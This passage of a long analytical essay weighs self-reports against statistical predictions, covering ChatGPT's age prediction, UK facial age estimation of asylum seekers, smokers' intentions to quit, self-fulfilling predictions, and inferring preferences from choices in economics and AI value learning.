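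There is little public evidence on accuracy. Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video* cites a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI's system at one point misidentified minors as adults about 12 percent of the time. Around 100 million teenagers use ChatGPT each week, so that error rate could affect about 12 million of them, although many may have given their real age. OpenAI told the Journal that its system performs to industry standards and that no such system will be foolproof.

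No one has published a comparable figure for adults whom the system mistakes for minors, so nobody outside the company can calculate how often a flag is right. ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users, most of them adults, so mistakenly flagging 1 percent of adults would affect roughly nine million people.

The system may also miss minors who say how old they are. In tests for the Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, accounts registered to adults never switched to the teen version over many days, even when the testers said they were 13 and the chatbot acknowledged it. Test accounts may not resemble a real teenager's, so this doesn't give a general error rate. But a user who has claimed to be an adult gains nothing by admitting that she is 13. Unless she is joking or testing the system, her admission is much better evidence of her age than the times of day she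 uses the chatbot, and it should at least prompt an age check.

### Facial age estimation at the UK border

People usually gain from seeming older online, but someone who arrives in Britain alone to seek asylum may gain from seeming younger, because children get better protection. *Facial age estimation* (2026), a guide from the UK Home Office, says that some adults claim to be children for this reason, some children claim to be adults so that they can stay with friends, and some people don't know how old they are.

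If immigration officers doubt the age of someone without documents, they may treat him as an adult for the time being only if two officers independently think that his appearance and demeanor "very strongly suggest" that he is significantly over 18. Otherwise he goes to a local authority as a child, and social workers often carry out a longer assessment. The Home Office is testing software during 2026 that estimates age from a photograph of the face. It intends to use the software at the border from 2027, with officers still making the decision.

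So an officer would have the age the young man gave, their own impression and a computer's estimate. According to the guide, even the best systems have an error of around 2.5 years for people between 16 and 18, which is more than the gap between a 16-year-old and an adult.

Lighthouse Reports, a group of investigative journalists, obtained an internal Home Office report from April 2025 on tests of seven age-estimation algorithms. Even the best supplier's system tended to overestimate minors' ages, and on average it estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. For girls from sub-Saharan Africa, the average error was 4.6 years. Sub-Saharan Africans were also the largest group whose ages officials questioned in 2025.

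The journalists then examined test results from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) for Cognitec, the German company that the Home Office has chosen. On photographs that border officers took quickly with webcams, Cognitec's system classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds as adults. On better photographs from an immigration office, it still misclassified more than a third. Across all the sets of photographs, it misclassified more than half of the 16-year-olds from West Africa and less than a quarter of those from Eastern Europe.

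Suppose an officer thinks a young man is equally likely to be 16 or an adult. On these figures, an adult result from a webcam photograph should raise the officer's estimate that he is an adult from 50 percent to less than 60 percent, even if the software recognized every adult correctly, because more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds get the same result. An under-18 result could be stronger evidence, at least that he isn't much older than he says, because few 25-year-olds get one.

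The software would therefore be better at supporting a young person's claim than at refuting it. An officer who wanted to treat someone as an adult could see an estimate of 19 and feel more confident, even though the estimate adds almost no evidence.

Officers and the software also both rely partly on the person's face, which may look older after a dangerous journey, so both may be wrong for the same reason. Their agreement is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent assessments. The internal report suggested that stress and hardship might affect accuracy, but it couldn't separate their effect from that of the poor-quality photographs taken on arrival.

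### Setting a safety margin

Shops that sell alcohol often ask for identification from anyone who looks under 25, though the legal age is 18. The Home Office guide says the department's software could allow a similar margin but gives no figure. If officers paid attention only to estimates of 25 or more, far fewer children would be at risk.

A margin doesn't protect everyone equally. Lighthouse Reports found that with a threshold of 24, Cognitec's system was more than ten times as likely to misclassify a 16-year-old from West Africa as one from Eastern Europe. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining facial age estimation*, gives NIST figures for another test, in which one algorithm estimated 84 percent of 17-year-old West African men to be 25 or older, compared with 6 percent of Eastern European men the same age. Such an estimate from that algorithm would therefore be almost no evidence that a West African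 man is an adult, though it would be strong evidence for an Eastern European man.

A wider margin also makes more adults prove their age. Rijo reports that when NIST raised the threshold from age 25 to 31 for one company's system, the share of minors who passed as adults fell from 2.9 to 0.3 percent, but the share of adults who had to provide further proof rose from 8 to 20 percent. In an online shop, these adults have to find their driver's license, but at the border the authorities may house them with children.

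The right threshold depends on how bad each mistake is, as it did for the furniture shop. Officers should treat someone as an adult only when:

chance that he is an adult > harm of treating a child as an adult ÷ (harm of treating a child as an adult + harm of treating an adult as a child)

If treating a child as an adult were nine times as harmful as treating an adult as a child, officers would have to be 90 percent sure that someone was an adult before treating them as one. An officer who initially thought the two equally likely would need evidence that multiplies the odds of adulthood by nine, and an adult result on a webcam photograph multiplies them by less than 1.5. People disagree about the ratio, and placing a grown man in a children's home can do serious harm. But the policy that officers must think someone is *significantly* over 18 implies that the government regards treating a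 child as an adult as the worse mistake.

### The objections and the Home Office's reply

Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan, citing the weaker results for Africans. Collings (2026), in *EFF Joins 60+ Groups Urging the UK to Halt Face Estimation*, describes a joint letter from more than 60 organizations to the responsible minister. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium takes the narrower position that AI should never be the deciding factor in a decision about age and that any use needs strong safeguards, according to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*. Foxglove complained in October 2026, on its campaign page *Email Shabana Mahmood*, that the government still hadn't published its assessments of the plan's likely effects.

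In *Classified Before Heard*, Jha (2026) is more concerned about when officers would use the software. Officers decide the young person's age at the start, before a social worker takes part and usually before he has talked to a lawyer. The young person can't appeal and can only ask a court for judicial review, which examines whether officials acted lawfully. If officers class him as an adult, he may have to live in adult accommodation and go through the adult asylum procedure, and the authorities may detain him. He also loses the right to have a responsible adult with him at his interview.

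The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that the software "does not replace or overrule human judgement" and that officers will always treat a person as a child when they are uncertain of the person's age. It has also commissioned an independent review of its tests from the National Physical Laboratory. The assurances about human judgement address the fear that a computer will decide by itself, but not the worry that an unreliable estimate will make officers too sure of someone's age and so deprive a child of the benefit of the doubt.

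A better argument for the software is that officers already make serious mistakes without it. A boy whom Context calls Jean told officials that he was 16. They said he was too tall for that, recorded his age as 26 and sent him to live with hundreds of adults. Jha cites an official inspection of 100 initial decisions. Local authorities later decided the cases of 29 people whom officers had treated as adults, and found that 22 of them were children. An estimate from a photograph might have helped some of them.

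But the software could also have made things worse, and neither the Home Office guide nor Lighthouse's analysis compares officers who use it with officers who don't. The government needs that comparison most, and could make it during the present tests by asking officers to record a decision before and after they see the estimate, then checking both decisions against the ages of people who later obtain documents. In the meantime, it would be safest to use the estimate only to help the claimant. Officers could treat a low estimate as a reason to accept his claim and ignore a high one, although this would let in some adults who look young.

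### Who bears the mistakes

| | Loan applicant | Adult using ChatGPT | Asylum seeker who says he is a child |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim | "I will repay." | "I am an adult." | "I am under 18." |
| Cost if the institution wrongly disbelieves it | She pays more or gets no loan | Restrictions, or some loss of privacy to remove them | He may live among adults or end up in detention |
| Cost if the institution wrongly believes it | The lender loses money | A minor loses safeguards | Children may live with an adult |
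| Proof the person can offer | Pay records, property or a guarantor | A selfie or an identity document | Often none at first; later a full assessment or a court case |

OpenAI can reasonably make adults prove their age because most can do so in a few minutes, and those who won't can still use the product. This limits the harm of a mistaken flag, so the company can flag people on fairly weak evidence. The same reasoning would be wrong at the border, where a mistake does far more harm and many young people have no documents. If a person can't get proof, not having it is little indication of whether he is telling the truth.

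This also affects which mistakes come to light. An adult placed in ChatGPT's teen version will complain, but a fifteen-year-old with the adult version has no reason to. Similarly, a child whom border officers class as an adult may go to a lawyer, while an adult classed as a child will usually keep quiet. So the inspection's finding that 22 of 29 people were children doesn't show that officers are wrong three-quarters of the time. It covered only cases that reached a local authority, which probably included the most doubtful ones. POST, the UK Parliament's science office, notes that adults mistakenly placed with children may put them at risk. To find out how often that happens, the government would have to recheck a random sample of everyone whose age it had questioned, including people who had no complaint.

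## Predictions of what a person will choose

Whether a smoker quits depends partly on what she decides, unlike an asylum seeker's age. Suppose a smoker named Ruth says "I will quit," but a model built from thousands of smokers' records gives her a 5 percent chance of being off cigarettes in a year.

Ruth's statement and the model's estimate may not disagree. She may be stating an intention, which the model doesn't estimate, and even if she is making a forecast, she could be one of the 5 in 100 who succeed. The estimate directly conflicts only with the claim that she will *probably* quit. Still, it would be odd for her to say, "I'm going to quit, though I almost certainly won't." Seriously deciding to do something seems to involve some confidence that one will do it, and the low estimate makes that confidence look unjustified.

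### How often people do what they intend

Psychologists use the term "intention-behavior gap" for people's failure to do what they intend. *The Intention–Behavior Gap* (Sheeran and Webb, 2016) reports an average correlation of 0.53 between intentions and later behavior, from 422 studies. Intentions predicted behavior better than attitudes, perceived risk or personality did. For exercise, *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) found a correlation of 0.41 across 92 studies.

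When people's actions differ from their intentions, it is usually because they intended to act and didn't. Prestwich et al. (2015) cite a review of research on exercise, condom use and cancer screening, in which a median of 47 percent of people who intended to act did not. Only 7 percent of those who did not intend to act acted anyway.

"I won't" is therefore much stronger evidence than "I will." If half of a group intends to act, then by these figures "I will" multiplies the odds of action by about 2.6, while "I won't" divides them by almost 6. If the model's 5 percent described smokers in general, and quitting followed the same pattern, Ruth's statement would raise her chance to about 12 percent. But if the builders used data only from smokers who had said they would quit, the 5 percent already reflects her statement.

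The gap between intention and action varies widely. *Beyond the cross‐section* (Jekauc, Voelkle and colleagues, 2025) cites a gap of 46 percent for physical activity. In a 2026 study, *Physical activity behavior pathway from intention to action in older adults*, only 60 of the 332 older adults who intended to be active reached the recommended level, a gap of 82 percent. Among the university students in *From Intention to Enactment*, the gap was 35 percent. But that study compared students' intentions with how active they said they already were, and someone who already exercises can easily intend to continue. Ruth has to break a habit, and intentions predict habitual behavior less well.

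People who intend to do something may also differ from others in ways that explain their behavior. *Does Changing Behavioral Intentions Engender Behavior Change?* (Webb and Sheeran, 2006) combines 47 experiments to test whether intentions themselves affect behavior. In each experiment, researchers had strengthened some participants' intentions. A medium-to-large change in intentions changed behavior by 0.36 standard deviations on average, which means that the average person with a strengthened intention did more of the behavior than about 64 percent of the comparison group. Ruth's decision can therefore affect what she does, but the effect is usually modest.

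People sometimes fail to do what they intended because they forget. In one experiment that Sheeran and Webb describe, 8 percent of healthy young participants forgot to carry out an intended action after a five-second delay, and 24 percent forgot when they also had something else to attend to. When calm, people also make plans that don't allow for how they will feel during a craving.

The best sign that someone will carry out an intention is that it stays the same over time. Jekauc and colleagues cite a study in which about half the variation in exercise intentions came from changes within the same person, so what someone says on Monday may be a poor guide to what they will intend on Friday. Asking again a few weeks later would help show whether the intention has lasted. Repeating the question would be less useful for checking whether a teenager is an adult, because her date of birth doesn't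 change.

### When other people predict better

Other people have an advantage in predicting someone who is too optimistic about herself. Students, for example, tend to underestimate how long their coursework will take. In 1999 the psychologists Tara MacDonald and Michael Ross asked university students, their roommates and their parents to predict how long the students' dating relationships would last. The students were more confident than the others, but their forecasts tended to be less accurate.

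Yet the students' ratings of how good their relationships were predicted more accurately than their roommates' or parents' ratings which relationships would last. The students had better information than the observers but made worse forecasts from it. Clinicians were also better at gathering information than at combining it, so someone who wants to predict whether Ruth will quit should ask her how bad the withdrawal was last time and whether anyone at home smokes, then give her answers to the model. Her own estimate of her chances is probably less useful.

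However, correcting her optimism could make her do worse. Sheeran and Webb describe research by Zhang and Fishbach in which people who set optimistic goals put in more effort and did better than people who set realistic ones. An optimistic forecast may therefore help someone succeed even if it is inaccurate.

### Believing against the odds

In *Belief and Difficult Action* (2012), the philosopher Berislav Marušić considers a smoker much like Ruth. The smoker decides to quit and throws away her cigarettes, although she knows that she is statistically very likely to smoke again. If she believes she will quit, she seems to be ignoring the evidence. If she doesn't believe it, her decision doesn't seem serious. *A crisis of commitment* (Oxford University Press, 2015) raises the same problem about promising to be faithful to someone for life.

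In his book *Evidence and Agency*, Marušić argues that a person can rationally believe she will succeed when success is up to her. Marušić and Schwenkler, in *Agency and Evidence*, explain the idea with a marathon that assigns its places by lottery. A runner has an 80 percent chance of getting a place and, if she gets one, an 80 percent chance of running. A bookmaker would offer the same odds on both, but the runner can't treat them alike. She has to plan for losing the lottery because she can't decide its outcome. Whether she then runs is her decision, and if that decision depended on whether she still felt like running on the day, she wouldn't really have decided.

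Suppose a woman plans to run a race. An injured ankle that morning would give her a reason not to run, but merely wanting to stay in bed would not. She can guard against the injury by avoiding basketball, and against wanting to stay in bed by watching inspiring films about runners, but she treats only the injury as something that could justify changing her plan.

Marušić and Schwenkler's argument depends on a difference between forecasting and deciding. Someone who forecasts that a politician will run for office needs evidence, because whether the politician runs doesn't depend on the forecast. A runner who concludes "I will run" is making a decision. She needs evidence about the date, the cost and the training, but they hold that she doesn't need evidence that she will follow through. Their view is close to agentialism, which emphasizes making up one's own mind.

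Marušić and Schwenkler say that Ruth should consider how hard quitting is when she decides whether it is worth the effort and how to go about it. The difficulty may also prevent her from *knowing* that she will quit. They compare this with someone who does a long calculation correctly but no longer knows the answer once she learns that she often makes mistakes in such calculations. In the 3:AM interview *evidence agency and bad faith*, Marušić adds that the argument doesn't extend to impossible actions, because those aren't up to us.

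Evidentialists, who think people should believe what their evidence supports, can reply that this permits wishful thinking. A gambler who has broken nine promises to stop could say that keeping the tenth is up to him, but so was keeping the first nine. Marušić would answer that the gambler must also acknowledge how difficult stopping is. That is reasonable, but the gambler's best evidence of the difficulty is how often he and people like him have failed.

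The gambler also needs that evidence to choose precautions. Banning himself from every casino would mean less time with his friends, and may be worth it only if he would probably fail otherwise. Marušić accepts that people sometimes have to look at themselves as an observer would when they choose such precautions. But if the gambler believes he will probably fail without the ban, it is hard to see why he should set the same evidence aside when someone asks whether he will succeed. The evidentialists seem to be right about what he should believe.

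They still have to explain how Ruth can make a serious commitment. *Promising to Try* (2015) sets out Marušić's objection to the suggestion that she promise only to try. If trying includes resisting every temptation, the promise is as hard to keep as a promise to quit. If it doesn't, she has committed herself to too little.

It may be better for Ruth to promise specific steps, such as seeing her doctor on Tuesday, keeping nicotine patches by her bed and calling her sister before buying a pack. She has good reason to expect to do most of these, and she can intend to quit without predicting that she will. People often need both a decision and an estimate of whether they will carry it out. Someone who has firmly decided to finish a long hike may still tell a friend where to collect her if she gives up. Marušić and Schwenkler think it is incoherent to conclude "I will run the marathon, though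 there is a 20% chance that I won't," but the first half can express a decision and the second half an estimate.

Marušić is right that Ruth's odds of relapsing don't give her a reason to smoke. If she thinks, "I'll probably relapse, so I may as well have one now," she is using a prediction of relapse as an excuse to relapse.

### Can a prediction oblige the chooser to believe it?

Donald MacKay, who studied the brain, gave a different reason why a person need not accept a prediction of her own choice. In *Man as a Mechanism* (1960), he imagined a scientist who knows everything about a woman's brain and writes down what she is about to decide. If she reads the prediction and believes it, her brain changes, so the prediction may no longer be correct. MacKay concluded that she would be wrong to believe it, even if the scientist had made no mistake.

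Anyone who accepts the astronomers' theory and data has to accept their date for an eclipse, and believing the date doesn't affect when the eclipse happens. MacKay's *Scientific Beliefs about Oneself* (1970) calls this "unconditional assent." A person making a free choice isn't similarly bound to accept a prediction of that choice.

One objection is that the scientist could allow for the effect of the prediction. MacKay accepted this for breathing. Reading the prediction might excite Ruth and make her breathe faster, but the scientist could calculate that effect and write down a figure that would be right once she had read it. MacKay thought this was impossible for the part of the brain that takes in the prediction. Helmut Fink disagrees in *Indeterminacy of a Free Choice*. He argues that if the brain follows fixed physical laws, reading a prediction is one more physical process, so the scientist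 could look for a prediction that stays true after Ruth reads it.

There isn't always a prediction that will come true once the person has heard it. If Ruth insists on doing the opposite of whatever anyone predicts, both "you will smoke tonight" and "you won't" will turn out false if she is told them. A less contrary person might fulfill a prediction adjusted for the effect of hearing it, but this doesn't fully answer MacKay. Suppose that Ruth will smoke tonight if she believes the prediction and won't if she dismisses it. She would be right either to believe it or to dismiss it, whereas anyone who dismisses a correct prediction of an eclipse is wrong.

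If Ruth would smoke tonight whether or not she believed the prediction, MacKay's argument gives her no reason to reject it, because believing it wouldn't make it false. Her model also isn't based on the state of her brain. It may use her purchases and previous attempts to quit, which don't change when she reads the prediction. Experiments are needed to find out whether reading it changes what she does next.

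The scientist might also leave the paper in a drawer. MacKay accepted that outsiders could then confirm the prediction, but he denied that it was simply true, because he thought a truth was something that anyone would be right to believe. Fink prefers the philosopher John Watkins's account, in which such predictions assume that other things stay equal. The full prediction would be something like "Ruth will smoke tonight if nobody tells her about this," which can be true for everyone, including Ruth. On either view, MacKay's argument gives a doctor who reads the paper and keeps quiet no reason to doubt the prediction.

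### Predictions that help bring about the outcome

A self-fulfilling prophecy is a prediction that comes true because of how people use it. King and Mertens (2023), in *Self-fulfilling Prophecy in Practical and Automated Prediction*, describe four elements: someone treats the prediction as credible, they act on it, the thing predicted is sensitive to that action, and the predicted outcome follows. If Ruth's doctor believes the 5 percent and so doesn't offer her counseling, and she relapses for lack of it, the prediction has helped cause the relapse.

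In a 1968 study, Robert Rosenthal and Lenore Jacobson picked about 20 percent of the children in a school at random and told their teachers that a test showed these children were about to make remarkable intellectual gains. Eight months later, those children's IQ scores had risen significantly more than the other children's. Later reviewers warned against exaggerating the size of such effects.

King and Mertens are especially concerned that a self-fulfilling prediction hides its own errors. They imagine police software with a bug that makes its predictions of high-crime areas essentially random. One captain sends extra officers to those areas. The officers record more crime there, so the software looks accurate. Another captain leaves patrols unchanged and notices that the predictions are wrong.

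A stop-smoking clinic could make the first captain's mistake. If it gives no help to patients with low scores, many of them will keep smoking, and its records will seem to confirm the scores. The clinic could test this by helping some low-scoring patients chosen at random. A prediction can also make itself false, for example if Ruth is so annoyed by the 5 percent that she quits to prove it wrong.

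### Showing people their scores

A person may change her behavior after seeing a prediction about herself, even if nobody else acts on it. Bauer and Gill (2023), in *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall*, tested this with 566 people who played the borrower in an investment game. An investor could keep 10 units of money, worth 10 cents each, or hand them over, in which case the borrower received 30 units and could return any amount.

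Before deciding, some borrowers learned that a machine-learning model had used their survey answers to predict whether they would return more than 10 units. They had to say how much they would return under each possible prediction before seeing their own, so the researchers could compare how the same person responded to a correct and an incorrect prediction.

| What borrowers learned | Average amount returned |
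|---|---|
| Nothing about a prediction | 12.15 |
| Model predicted more than 10, and the investor knew | 13.45 |
| Model predicted more than 10, and the investor didn't know | 13.22 |
| Model predicted 10 or less, and the investor knew | 9.13 |
| Model predicted 10 or less, and the investor didn't know | 10.45 |

On average, borrowers moved toward the prediction. An unfavorable prediction had more effect when the investor had seen it and invested anyway. Those borrowers thought the investor expected only 5.79 units back, compared with 12.56 when there was no prediction. They may have taken the investment as a sign that a small repayment was acceptable.

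Predictions changed how much borrowers repaid mainly when they didn't match the borrower's usual behavior, which Bauer and Gill estimated from a survey question about returning favors. Borrowers whose answers suggested that they would repay well returned 13.73 units without a prediction, but 9.49 when they and the investor learned of an unfavorable one. Favorable predictions raised repayments from borrowers whose answers suggested that they would repay little. Predictions that matched the borrower's usual behavior had no significant effect.

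The sums were small, and because borrowers answered for both predictions, some may have guessed that the researchers wanted to see a difference. The survey question correctly classified only 63.4 percent of the borrowers who saw no prediction. But the model, which used 12 traits, was right only 63 percent of the time in its own test on other people, so asking one good question seems to have worked about as well.

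### An accurate prediction that does harm

In 2020 the computer scientist Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term "performative prediction" for cases in which using a model changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose 20 percent of a clinic's patients quit smoking when nobody tells them their chances. A model learns this from the clinic's records, and the clinic starts announcing its predictions to patients. Low figures discourage them, so that:

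share who quit = 2% + 0.6 × chance announced

announce 20% → 14% quit; announce 14% → about 10% quit; announce 5% → 5% quit

If the clinic keeps updating the model with its latest results, the predictions will fall until they settle at 5 percent. The model will then be accurate for the group, even though four times as many patients would have quit if the clinic had said nothing. Announcing 50 percent would lead 32 percent to quit, but the announcement would be false.

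The 5 percent in this example accounts for the prediction's own effect on the patient. It is accurate for patients who believe it, but a patient who ignores it still has a 20 percent chance, if ignoring it has the same effect as never hearing it. MacKay's point therefore applies to her, and she doesn't have to accept the prediction just because it was accurate for patients who believed it. This argument requires evidence that disclosure changes the outcome this much, since for many predictions it may have little effect.

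### What a listener may believe and what Ruth may decide

Ruth's sister can believe both that Ruth sincerely intends to quit and that she will probably smoke again. She bases the first belief mainly on what Ruth says, and the second on what the model predicts, adjusted for anything important that Ruth knows but the model's data leave out. A life insurer can charge Ruth smokers' rates until she has stopped for long enough, without accusing her of lying.

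Marušić would allow the people close to Ruth to trust her against the odds if she is trustworthy. But it is hard to judge whether she is trustworthy about quitting without considering how reliable she has been. Her sister can still show trust by taking the decision seriously, keeping cigarettes out of the house and answering the phone at midnight, even while thinking that Ruth will probably relapse.

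Ruth can still decide to quit. Even with a 5 percent chance of success, trying is worthwhile when it risks little and succeeding could add years to her life. The low odds are a good reason to accept medication, avoid friends who smoke for a while and plan what to do after a lapse. She should be more cautious about promises that other people will rely on. If a surgeon will operate only on patients who have stopped smoking, testing her shortly before the operation is safer than relying on what she said in the spring.

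If a smoker asks for the estimate of her chance of quitting, her doctor shouldn't hide it, but should explain what it describes. "About 5 percent of people like you are still off cigarettes after a year" leaves out whether those people had any help. If they had none, the doctor should say so and tell her how much better people do with treatment.

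## Learning what people value from what they do

Ruth's model estimated whether she would quit smoking, and nobody doubted that she wanted to. A program that inferred her wishes from her purchases might conclude that she wants to smoke, because she buys a pack every day. Since the 1930s, economists have inferred what people want from what they choose, and many AI researchers have adopted the method. It works well as long as people choose what they value. When people might not be choosing what they value, someone has to decide which choices to count as mistakes, and they can't decide that from the choices alone.

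### Revealed preference

A stated preference is what a person says she wants, and a revealed preference is what an observer infers she wants from her choices. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced the idea of revealed preference in 1938. According to *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* (Beck, 2024), he hoped to rid economics of "utility," or how much people like things, because economists widely believed that nobody could measure it.

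Samuelson wanted to do without utility, so he put conditions on choices instead. For example, if a shopper buys apples when she could have afforded pears, she shouldn't later buy pears when she could have afforded the apples. Later economists proved that if someone's choices are consistent enough, some utility function fits them, and in 1967 Sydney Afriat showed how to construct one from a finite list of purchases. Economists now use such functions to predict choices in new situations.

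The approach also changed what "preference" meant. Earlier theories started from what people liked and worked out what they would choose. *Rationality, Behavioural Economics and Amartya Sen* explains that revealed preference theory starts from choices, and that a preference is only a formal description of those choices, without reference to motives.

There are good reasons to trust choices more than words. A shopper gives up money to buy apples but nothing to say she likes them. Statements may also fail to predict behavior, and people may say what they think a researcher wants to hear.

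The economist Amartya Sen criticized the approach in *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973). One of his examples was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two prisoners gets a shorter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do better if both keep quiet than if both confess. Suppose both keep quiet because they think it is wrong to betray a partner. An observer who equates choice with preference will conclude that each man likes this outcome best. But each may still prefer to go home early while his partner stays in prison, and keep quiet despite that preference. The simplest way to find out what he prefers is to ask him. Sen thought economists had overestimated how hard it is to learn about people by talking to them, and underestimated how hard it is to learn about them from their behavior.

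Choices also depend on beliefs. In an example Beck discusses, Sam eats a whole spoonful of wasabi because she thinks it is avocado cream. Someone who saw only the choice might conclude that she likes wasabi and offer her more.

According to Hédoin's *Sen's criticism of revealed preference theory and its 'neo-samuelsonian critique'*, defenders of revealed preference consider Sen's arguments harmless. They have a point when the aim is to forecast behavior. An economist estimating how a tax will affect cake sales doesn't need to know whether buyers are glad they eat it. Sen's criticism matters much more when someone uses inferred preferences to act on a person's behalf, as AI researchers want to do.

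### From choices to a reward function

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome according to how good it is for a person. In inverse reinforcement learning, a program observes someone's behavior and looks for a reward function that would make the behavior sensible. The program can then choose actions that score well on that function.

A program could instead copy the behavior, but it would also copy mistakes and do poorly in unfamiliar situations. A car that has learned to imitate a driver's steering on one road may steer badly on another. If it has learned that the driver wants to arrive soon without hitting anything, it can plan a new route and perhaps drive better than the driver.

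Early methods looked for a reward function under which the observed behavior beat the alternatives by as much as possible. People are not that consistent, so researchers now usually assume that better options are more likely but not certain to be chosen. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, give the standard formula for this "noisily rational" choice:

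probability of choosing an option ∝ e^(β × expected value of the option)

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to," and e is a constant of about 2.718. The number β describes how closely choices follow values. At zero the person chooses at random, and as β grows she picks the best option more and more reliably. With only two options, A and B, the formula becomes:

chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of A − value of B)))

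Researchers also use this formula to train chatbots. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a program fits a reward function to their comparisons, and the chatbot learns to produce answers that score well. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) traces this method to revealed preference theory and notes that AI researchers have largely adopted the underlying assumption without considering alternatives. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) adds that the method treats all feedback alike, so it can't distinguish a deep moral commitment from a passing taste. If one person rejects an answer because it is cruel and another rejects one because it is too long, the program records only that each person preferred the other answer in the pair.

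### Three explanations for the same cake

Suppose a man called Daniel says he wants to eat less sugar. His office cafeteria offers him cake or fruit after lunch, and he takes the cake 80 percent of the time. He may simply value the cake more than the fruit. He may value his health more but give in to temptation when the cake is in front of him. A stranger possibility is that he systematically picks whatever he values less. To cover all three, we can add a term for temptation to the formula:

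chance of cake = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × (value of cake − value of fruit + temptation)))

| Explanation | Value of cake − value of fruit | Temptation | β | Chance of cake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He values the cake | 1.39 | 0 | 1 | 80% |
| He values health but is tempted | −1.00 | 2.39 | 1 | 80% |
| He chooses against his values | −1.39 | 0 | −1 | 80% |

The units are arbitrary, but the signs matter. All three explanations predict Daniel's lunches equally well, but they imply different ways to help him. A considerate host should serve the cake if Daniel values it, and fruit in the other two cases.

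Some of the ambiguity is harmless. Doubling β and halving every value would leave the predictions unchanged, and Daniel would still rank cake and fruit in the same order. The ambiguity is a problem when another explanation predicts the same choices but reverses that order.

More data seems likely to help. The cafeteria could have Daniel order his dessert the day before, when no cake is in sight. If temptation then falls to zero, he would order cake only 27 percent of the time under the second explanation, but still 80 percent under the first. So if he mostly orders fruit in advance, he was probably giving in to temptation at lunch.

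That conclusion is reasonable, but it assumes that the advance order is closer to what he values. Suppose his colleagues can see the order form. Perhaps he values the cake by 1.39, as in the first row, and a wish to look disciplined pushes him 2.39 the other way whenever he fills in the form. This also predicts 27 percent, but now his choices at lunch reflect his values and the advance orders are the mistake. Making the form private would test this explanation, but it wouldn't rule out others, such as a wish to look disciplined to himself.

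### Why simplicity cannot choose

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that choosing the simplest theory that fits the data, as scientists usually do, doesn't work for inferring values from behavior.

An explanation of someone's behavior can be divided into a reward function, which represents what the person values, and a "planner," which turns those values into actions and includes all the person's biases. Even if an observer knew exactly what the person would do in every situation, any reward function would fit that behavior if paired with a suitable planner. The proof takes one line, because a planner could ignore the person's values and produce the observed actions regardless.

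A program could therefore predict every dessert Daniel will choose without determining whether he values cake. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that nobody can derive what ought to be from what is without further assumptions. Mistakes about Daniel's values could also be serious, because whatever an assistant does for him, some reward function consistent with all his behavior would put its shortfall at no less than half the maximum possible.

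Simplicity might be expected to rule out the silly explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure it by the length of the shortest computer program that produces an explanation, and find that some of the silliest are among the shortest. Here are three, applied to Daniel:

- He values nothing, and just happens to act as he does.
- He values doing whatever he does at each moment, so he never makes a mistake.
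- He dislikes whatever he does at each moment, and always does what he dislikes most.

Once a program contains a description of Daniel's behavior, each of these takes only a line or two more. A sensible account needs much more detail, such as how strong temptation is when he is tired and how far he misjudges next week's appetite. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this detail makes the sensible account longer, though they present that part of their argument as a conjecture.

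They also show that any sensible account has an opposite that is about as simple. If Daniel values health and is moderately bad at pursuing it, a program can reverse both his values and how he acts on them. The two reversals cancel out, so the behavior stays the same, and they add very little to the program's length. An observer therefore can't use simplicity to determine whether Daniel wants to be healthy or ill.

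The result depends on measuring length in a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the right answer is one character long. It also doesn't show that values are unknowable. People judge one another's desires and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share some assumptions, not learned from observation alone, about which desires are likely and what counts as roughly rational behavior. They call these normative assumptions, and say that a program will also need some to learn values.

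Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose assuming "resource rationality," which means that people make sensible use of limited time, memory and attention. A habit, for example, saves the effort of planning. An observer who assumes this can dismiss the idea that Daniel carefully works out what is best for him and then does the opposite, because nobody short of time would go to that trouble. The observer can also give more weight to choices Daniel thought about for longer.

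Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that assuming resource rationality may avoid the problem with relying on simplicity. Armstrong and Mindermann had considered related ideas and thought them extremely difficult to apply. They also objected that these ideas assume people's goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they don't. Even if resource rationality works, it is the kind of assumption they said was necessary. It seems good for ruling out absurd explanations, but less useful for telling a man who loves cake from a man who is tempted by it, because quickly taking the cake could be a sensible habit for either.

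### What asking adds

So far the observer has considered only Daniel's dessert choices, but Daniel also said that he wants to eat less sugar. Suppose that before he spoke, the observer thought it equally likely that he valued the cake or was tempted by it. If 60 percent of tempted people say they want less sugar, and 20 percent of people who value the cake say it because it sounds responsible, then his statement raises the chance that he is tempted from 50 to 75 percent, while watching another hundred lunches might not have changed the estimate at all.

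The calculation assumes that what people say is connected to what they value. Speaking is also behavior, so Armstrong and Mindermann's argument applies to it. A man who always acts against his values might speak against them too, so his words would fit the reversed explanation as well as his lunches do. People rightly assume that others usually mean what they say, but this is also a normative assumption. Asking Daniel for his opinion therefore replaces a doubtful assumption, that his choices at lunch show what he values, with one that is often safer.

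Relying on Daniel's statement isn't always safer. It is a good guide only if he is honest, he knows what he values (which introspection may not tell him), and he has a settled view. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, describe evidence that people often form a preference while answering. More people favor a medical treatment when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, though the numbers are equivalent. People's preferences also vary with whether a researcher asks them to choose between options, rate them or put a price on them. If small changes in a question reverse Daniel's answer, he may have no firm preference for his lunches to contradict. Choosing can also shape preferences, since people often come to like an option more after picking it, particularly if they had no strong preference before.

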